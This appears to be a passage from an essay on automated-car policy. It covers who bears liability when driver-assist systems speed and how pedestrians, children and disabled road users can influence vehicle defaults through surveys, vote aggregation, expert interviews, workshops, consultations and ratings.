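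Almost everyone defending the system says the driver is responsible. A spokesman for the Flemish transport ministry, which approved it in Belgium, responded to the Brussels findings by saying that the driver "remains 100 per cent responsible" and must be ready to intervene. Police also hold the driver responsible. In Parker, Colorado, an officer stopped a Tesla doing 64 mph in a 45 mph zone, and the driver said he hadn't been driving. The police department published the video with a reminder that driver assistance doesn't replace the driver, according to TechRadar's *'I wasn't driving. I had Autopilot on'*.

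This rule helps victims because it holds a specific person, usually an insured one, responsible for the crash. An injured pedestrian doesn't have to prove a fault in software she can't inspect. The rule also gives the driver a reason to slow the car. The November reset may strengthen that reason, because a driver who turns the offset up on every trip would find it hard to claim she had forgotten about it.

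Liability can help prevent a crash only if the driver knows that the car is speeding. In Brussels, the car's screen showed the wrong speed limit on about nine out of ten stretches of road. A driver who trusted it would have thought she was driving legally, and one who remembered the road sign would have had to overrule the car. Johanna.be's report compares the system to a passenger who keeps assuring the driver that the limit is 50.

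The driver also has to pay attention. The introduction to Regulation 171 says that the better a system is, the more drivers trust it and the less they supervise it. It adds that cameras can monitor where a driver is looking but can't yet tell directly whether she is concentrating on the road. The threat of a fine may keep some drivers alert, but it works against the product's main attraction, which is that the car does most of the driving.

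Supervision helps the child only if the driver slows the car before the child appears, because even an attentive driver can't correct the speed at the last moment. At 45 km/h, a car covers the 10 metres to the child in 0.8 seconds, and at 33 km/h in 1.1 seconds. People often need longer than that to notice a hazard and press the brake, especially when they expect the car to react.

Whether drivers slow down depends on how the expected fine compares with the value of the time they save by speeding. Driving the 200 metres alongside a school at 45 km/h instead of 30 km/h saves 8 seconds, worth about 3 cents at the American value of travel time that Goodall cites. A $100 fine outweighs this saving if police catch more than about one in 3,400 such passes. For a driver who values her time ten times as highly, police would have to catch more than about one in 340.

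Police also tend to ignore slight speeding, so drivers adapt to enforcement rather than to the limit. Lambert says that drivers in Quebec can generally go 10 to 20 km/h over the limit without trouble, and he wanted to go 15 over. The ticket made him more careful about being caught, but his margin still didn't account for the risk to people on the crossing. At that speed, his car would have had 1.7 times as much kinetic energy as at the limit.

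Making only the driver liable can also weaken the manufacturer's incentive to be careful. Tesla decides how fast Standard drives, how the car reads signs and which settings appear in the menu. If the driver pays for every ticket and crash, Tesla can offer a faster profile to please customers and bear little of the cost. Tesla also took away its American drivers' exact control over speed but left them responsible for it. This is unfair to drivers and does nothing for pedestrians, because the party best able to change the speed has the least to lose.

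Liability works better if the manufacturer shares it. A driver should be liable for choosing Mad Max mode on a city street or for looking at her phone, and the manufacturer should be liable if the car exceeds the speed limit in its standard mode with the speed offset at zero. NHTSA comes close to this when it blames drivers for individual violations and recalls software that repeatedly causes them. But recalls follow reports of dangerous driving, and sometimes of injuries, whereas an approval test can find the same behaviour before the car is on sale.

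On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the posted limits in active school zones. The fleet has about 1,000 vehicles. The petitioner supplied links to three videos, and NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records no crashes. The agency has so far agreed only to decide whether the claim deserves a full investigation. If it does, NHTSA will have to judge the speeds set by Tesla's software in school zones, with no human driver to hold responsible.

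## How can pedestrians and other road users have a say?

A regulator that limits cars to 30 km/h beside a school has to get that number from somewhere. Pedestrians can try to influence it in several ways, which differ in who takes part, what they decide and whether carmakers have to follow the result:

| Route | Who takes part | What they can influence | Does it bind carmakers? |
|---|---|---|---|
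| Mass online survey | Anyone who visits the website | Whom a car should spare in a crash | No |
| Expert interviews | Specialists whom researchers invite | The reasons a car should consider | No |
| Public workshops | A small group of residents | Principles for how vehicles behave | Only if an authority adopts them |
| Statutory consultation | Mostly organisations | The rules for authorising vehicles | The final rules do |
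| Campaigning | Organised groups | Whatever regulators are deciding | No |
| Safety ratings | The ratings body and its members | Which tests earn a car points | No, but buyers see the result |

None of the routes that ask individuals directly produces a rule that a carmaker must follow.

### Forty million answers

The largest attempt to ask people what driverless cars should do is the Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a car whose brakes have failed. Each session has 13 dilemmas, each with two possible outcomes, and the visitor clicks on the one they prefer. In one, the car can kill either its passengers, who include an elderly couple and a girl, or a group crossing on a green light, which includes a doctor and a cat.

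Edmond Awad and colleagues collected about 40 million of these decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories (*The Moral Machine experiment*, 2018). The dilemmas tested nine preferences, such as sparing pedestrians over passengers and sparing people who cross legally over jaywalkers. According to MIT News, the three strongest were for saving humans over animals, many people over few, and the young over the old. The preference for pedestrians over passengers was much weaker.

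The researchers also found three clusters of countries with different moral preferences. In the "eastern" cluster, which includes many Asian countries, people favoured the young less strongly. A single worldwide default would therefore conflict with the preferences of people in some countries.

Visitors chose to take part, so even a large number of answers may not be representative. A popular preference can also be unlawful. German law forbids automated cars from weighing people by personal characteristics, so a car there couldn't favor the young, however many people wanted it to. The site also had no question about how fast a car should pass a parked van.

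### How many answers become one decision

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18,254,285 answers from 1,303,778 Moral Machine visitors to build a system that chooses between outcomes on the public's behalf. It works in four steps:

1. Each voter compares pairs of outcomes. The system describes an outcome by 23 features, including whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many there are of each of 20 types of character.
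2. Software infers each voter's weights on these features from their answers. An outcome's score is the sum of its features multiplied by the weights.
3. The software averages all the voters' weights into one set. It does this in advance, because a car in an emergency has no time to consult a million models.
4. In a dilemma, the car scores the available outcomes with the average weights and chooses the one with the highest score.

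The car would take the last step only if it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law didn't determine what to do.

In the second step, the software assumes that a voter with weights *β* chooses outcome *x* over outcome *z* with this probability:

P(*x* over *z*) = Φ(*β*·*x* − *β*·*z*)

Φ converts the difference in scores into a probability using the bell-shaped normal distribution. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 84%.

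Suppose a car must kill either one passenger or one pedestrian, and there are three voters. Two of them give a passenger's death a weight of −1.2 and a pedestrian's −1, so each would spare the passenger 58% of the time. The third gives a passenger's death −1 and a pedestrian's −2, and would spare the pedestrian 84% of the time. The average weights are about −1.13 for the passenger and −1.33 for the pedestrian. The car therefore spares the pedestrian, because the third voter's strong preference outweighs the weak preferences of the other two.

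After the averaging, the choice of voting rule makes little difference, so a group that loses out in the averaging can't expect much help from a different way of counting votes. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the outcome with the highest average score is a winner under many common rules, including counting first choices and awarding points by rank. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the analysis to other definitions of when one option dominates another, and again many well-known rules agree.

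The averaging itself seems to lose little information. In 3,000 test cases, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the average model's choice with the result of a vote based on rankings sampled from the individual models. The two matched 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten.

These figures don't show that the individual models are accurate. Visitors answered only about 14 questions each. In a separate test with simulated voters, even 30 answers each were enough to identify the group's preferred option only 84.3% of the time. Later work improved the predictions by assuming voters are alike in some ways, so each person's answers also help to model everyone else.

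### When the majority doesn't walk

Suppose 30% of a city's residents never travel by car and want cars to give pedestrians much more protection than the other 70% do. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) showed that averaging residents' preferences would let the minority win fewer than 30% of the disagreements.

They modelled a population of two groups, in which members of each group share the same weights and everyone's weights have the same overall strength. Their formula implies that a minority has less influence the more its views differ from the majority's. A 30% minority wins about 26% of the disputes if the groups disagree about half of all possible cases, but only about 13% if they disagree about five cases in six.

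This gets worse when people answer strategically. If the minority exaggerates its concern for pedestrians, the majority can always exaggerate enough in the other direction to get exactly the result it wants. Whenever the answers settle at a point where neither group gains by changing its own, the majority wins every dispute. If the groups are nearly equal in size and almost completely opposed, the answers may never settle.

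Feffer and colleagues argue informally that this requires no conspiracy, since each person only has to know roughly how the vote is going and how large the groups are. Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to exaggerate because their answers weren't going to control any car. They would have more reason if regulators made the result binding.

Real populations don't divide so neatly, since most people who drive also walk. A small group with strong views can also outweigh a larger one that hardly cares, as in the example with three voters. But if car users are the majority and care a lot about delay, averaging would give pedestrians little protection.

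Other ways of combining answers have their own problems. Taking the median of each weight removes an individual's incentive to lie, but in this model the majority wins every dispute even when everybody is honest. Letting one randomly chosen person decide would give the minority its 30% on average, and nobody would gain by lying. But this method ignores everyone else's opinion, and economists have objected that it leaves too much to chance. If the city drew one name and applied that person's answers to every car, pedestrians could have to live for years with answers that are bad for them.

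A better reply to the minority's complaint is to limit what the majority can vote on. Noothigattu and colleagues already apply the law before the vote. A legislature could first cap the risk that a car may impose on any one person, then let public preferences decide between the remaining options. In the earlier example of a car behind a cyclist, a limit of 5 units would rule out the close pass, and people could vote on whether the car should wait or move over. This isn't a complete answer, because a majority also elects the legislature, but courts and equality law can restrain a legislature in ways that don't apply to an online survey.

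A city could also choose voters according to what they have at stake. Some of the same researchers did this for a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees compared possible deliveries, many of them making up to 100 comparisons. The resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. For a street with a school, the voters could be pupils' families, residents, cyclists, bus drivers and car commuters. If each group had equal weight, commuters couldn't win just by being numerous. Somebody would still have to choose the groups, and that choice could determine the result.

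### Experts speaking for cyclists

Experts can consider ordinary driving in more detail than visitors to a website, but they must speak for people who aren't in the interview. Suryana and colleagues invited 35 experts and interviewed the 18 who agreed, planning 45 to 60 minutes for each interview. The experts came from fields including motion planning, law, ethics and traffic psychology, and most worked in the Netherlands, the United States or the United Kingdom. They put safety first in the case of a car behind a slow cyclist.

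The experts first described what a car should consider when planning any manoeuvre. They then watched a video of the cyclist case, predicted what would happen next and explained why. The researchers sorted the reasons from the first part into 13 categories, such as fairness, comfort and obeying the law, and noted whose interests or role each reason involved.

The record lists occupants beside reasons such as arriving sooner and avoiding harsh braking or "needless yielding". It lists vulnerable road users beside a recommendation to leave room for someone who might enter a junction, even if the law gives no reason to expect them. The expert who recommended this also wanted extra room wherever something blocks the car's view, which would cover the parked van. Engineers can use a record like this to check whether their cost function leaves out any of the reasons that concern people outside the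 car.

It is still a record of what specialists think those people need. Several experts argued that the car should overtake the cyclist even though this meant crossing double yellow lines, partly because a cyclist may find a car close behind her stressful. Only one expert, a specialist in law, explicitly said that the car should stay behind. A cyclist might agree about the stress but want the car to drop back instead of overtaking.

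Later in the interview, the experts had to imagine being the cyclist and rate from 0 to 100 how much the car considered her wish to feel safe. Suryana and colleagues left analysing those answers for future work. Asking cyclists the same question would be easy and probably more informative.

### Asking residents

A citizens' jury would let members of the public examine such questions in depth. Organisers usually select the members by lottery, let them question experts who disagree, and ask them for a recommendation. No citizens' jury appears to have set a default for automated cars. The closest example is a British project that combined an online survey with two workshops about a self-driving bus in a city (Reed, Houghton and colleagues, 2023, *Self-driving but guided by people*).

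The survey had 1,502 usable responses. People rated their agreement with 30 statements from 0 to 10, and these five have the most bearing on people outside the vehicle:

| Statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| The bus should take more risks to catch up after a delay | 3.39 |
| In an unavoidable collision with another vehicle, it should protect its passengers first | 5.23 |
| It should take emergency action to avoid a pedestrian who steps out, even if passengers might be injured | 6.96 |
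| It should break the rules of the road to avoid a collision | 7.32 |
| It should not break the rules to avoid holding up traffic | 7.68 |

The example in the last statement, crossing double white lines to overtake a cyclist riding at 14 mph, is almost the manoeuvre that several of the experts recommended to Suryana and colleagues. The two studies aren't strictly comparable, since one concerned a bus and the other a car whose passenger was in a hurry. Even so, the contrast suggests that a default written by specialists could differ from one written by the public.

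Respondents also disagreed more than the averages suggest. On protecting passengers first, a quarter chose the midpoint, the most common answer, and the rest were spread widely on both sides, so a regulator couldn't claim that the public had settled the question.

Of the 24 adults who accepted invitations to the workshops in London, 15 attended. Each workshop lasted about three hours. The participants strongly suggested that the bus should always obey the rules of the road, whereas the survey respondents wanted it to break a rule to prevent an injury. Reed and colleagues suggest that some of the answers may have differed because people understood the scenarios differently. A longer process, like a jury's, would give people time to find out whether they really disagree.

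Reed and colleagues also report that people considered the safety of other road users at least as important as that of passengers. One reason to put other road users first was that a passenger has chosen to use the technology, while a person crossing the street may not have. Participants broadly agreed on some "red lines", including that vehicles should not take risks to save time and should protect all road users equally. The rule against taking risks to save time would exclude most hurried driving profiles on a street with hidden kerbs. Equal protection is harder to apply, because it could mean giving everyone's risk the same weight or bringing everyone's risk to the same level.

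The project's larger aim was to turn such views into "ethical goal functions", mathematical descriptions of how a community expects vehicles to behave. These functions could differ between places and change over time. An owner could still choose a "sporty" or "comfortable" mode, provided the car stayed within the limits the community had helped to set. A government agency would oversee the process, so people unhappy with the result could respond in elections.

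This seems a good division of labour between occupants and everyone else, but the project didn't produce a working function. The proposed next step is to have people watch simulated vehicles and judge whether the behaviour is acceptable, which could provide the missing numbers. That work would also need a better sample, because most survey respondents came through Facebook and fifteen volunteers can't represent all pedestrians.

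### Britain's duty to consult

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to consult organisations that represent road users, the cause of road safety and the industry when preparing a statement of safety principles. Officials will use the statement to assess whether a vehicle can drive itself safely enough. The principles must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent" human drivers, and for safer roads in Great Britain overall.

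The secretary doesn't have to follow their advice, but the finished principles will affect which vehicles reach the road. A successful argument at this stage could therefore protect more pedestrians than millions of answers on a website.

The "careful and competent driver" standard is promising for pedestrians. It is stricter than a standard based on the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A careful and competent driver would also probably slow down beside a school where parked cars hide the kerb, even if the limit were 50 km/h. An authority could therefore use the standard to require more than obeying the speed limit.

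Much depends on how officials measure safety. Suppose careful human drivers would cause 6 deaths among car occupants and 4 among pedestrians over a certain distance, and automated cars would cause 2 and 5. Total deaths fall from 10 to 7, so the automated cars look safer, although they kill more pedestrians. A pedestrian group could reasonably ask for separate figures for people inside and outside the car, and for streets near schools. Officials would also hear from motoring organisations, because drivers are road users too.

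The Department for Transport asked for evidence on the principles in June 2025. At the time, the government planned to have the whole system in place in the second half of 2027. The Act's authorisation scheme covers vehicles that drive themselves without a person monitoring them, so the principles won't apply to a driver who supervises her car and selects a hurried profile.

### Letters and star ratings

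Groups without a formal role have to apply pressure from outside. On 30 April 2026, ETSC wrote to Stéphane Séjourné, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, about the approval of Tesla's supervised driving system. ETSC complained that the committee of member states votes in private, and that outside organisations have no formal opportunity to be properly informed, ask questions or give their views.

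ETSC asked the Commission to organise public discussions about hands-off driving outside motorways, and to put the system to a vote only once those discussions had reached consensus. It attached nine questions it had sent to the RDW in the Netherlands, including whether the RDW would publish its evidence of safety benefits, whether anyone had tested the system at night, and whether testing had taken place in other member states.

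The request for openness is hard to object to, especially since a car approved by one country's authority can be driven in another. Pedestrians there have no vote in the first country and may never see its test results. Requiring consensus goes too far, because any determined participant, including a carmaker, could block a decision. Publishing the main test results and allowing a fixed period for comments would give pedestrian groups a fair hearing without giving anyone a veto.

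Evidence can give such groups more influence than a letter alone. The Belgian campaigners who tested Tesla's system in Brussels had no seat on the committee either, but they gave regulators specific speed measurements to check. But few pedestrian groups can borrow a car and spend three days testing it.

Euro NCAP's ratings affect carmakers by influencing which cars customers buy. Its tests measure how badly the front of a car would injure a pedestrian and whether the car brakes for one. In one test, a child-sized dummy runs out from behind parked cars, much like the child at the school. To earn five stars, a car must also reach a minimum score for protecting people outside it.

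Euro NCAP's rating gives pedestrians' safety some commercial value, even to a buyer who never thinks about pedestrians. But pedestrians don't choose the tests or decide how many points each is worth. Euro NCAP's members include governments, motoring clubs, consumer groups and insurers' bodies, whose interests only partly overlap with those of someone who never travels by car. A braking test also begins when the danger appears, so it may not show how fast a car would have approached in its most hurried driving profile. Testing this too would make the rating more useful to pedestrians.

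### Reporting a car from the pavement

Once a car is on the road, the people around it may notice problems that the tests missed. In the United States, anyone can send NHTSA a safety complaint or petition it to investigate a defect, even if they have never owned the car. The petition about driverless taxis in school zones was filed this way. A witness can usually identify a robotaxi's company from the markings on the car.

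Reporting a private car is much harder. A pedestrian who has to step back onto the kerb can't tell whether software was driving, let alone which driving profile the owner had picked. At best, they can report the number plate, place and time.

A regulator could make that enough by passing the details to the manufacturer, which would check the car's log and report how fast the car was going, whether the automated system was on and which setting was active. The regulator wouldn't need to reveal the owner's name to the person complaining. The complaints would also give developers the pedestrian's side of events, which takeover logs don't record.

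The number of complaints would be a poor measure of danger. If residents of one street report one bad encounter in 50 and residents of another report one in 500, the regulator will receive ten times as many complaints from the first street even when both have the same number of bad encounters. The regulator should therefore respond to a report by examining logs from similar streets, including those with no complaints.

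### People who are still missing

Children have a great deal at stake but almost no say in how self-driving cars drive. They can't vote, they rarely answer government consultations, and everyone at the London workshops was an adult. Parents can speak for them, but parents who drive to school also have an interest in getting there quickly. Children who walk to school every day know things about their streets that traffic engineers don't, so organisers could at least ask children where they cross and which cars frighten them.

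Disabled pedestrians are easy to overlook in a mass survey. None of the Moral Machine's 20 characters is a wheelchair user, so visitors could not express a view about one. Better questions would not be enough if software then averaged the answers. In the model by Feffer and colleagues, a group making up 2% of the population that disagrees with everyone else on half of all cases gets its way in only about 1.3% of those disputes.

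On a street 7 metres wide, someone walking at 1.2 metres per second crosses in about 6 seconds, but a woman with a walking frame who moves at half a metre per second needs 14. If most people think a car should wait 8 seconds before it edges forward, a default based on their answers will suit nearly everyone but frighten her every time. It would be better to ask people who walk slowly how long they need, and have the car wait until they are clear. The occupants would then wait another 6 seconds on the few occasions when someone needed the extra time.

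Blind pedestrians may need things that sighted people wouldn't think to request. If a quiet electric car creeps towards a crossing and slows very gently, it may seem courteous to someone who can see it, but a person who relies on hearing may not be able to tell whether it has stopped. Designers are unlikely to learn this from averaging everyone's preferences or from occupants' comfort ratings.

Some people may stop walking on a street if the cars there are fast or unpredictable. An elderly man who gives up crossing to the shop won't appear in crash records, and he probably won't file a complaint or attend a workshop about a road he now avoids. A city could look for people like him by counting pedestrians before and after automated cars arrive, and by surveying people at home to reach those who have stopped walking there.
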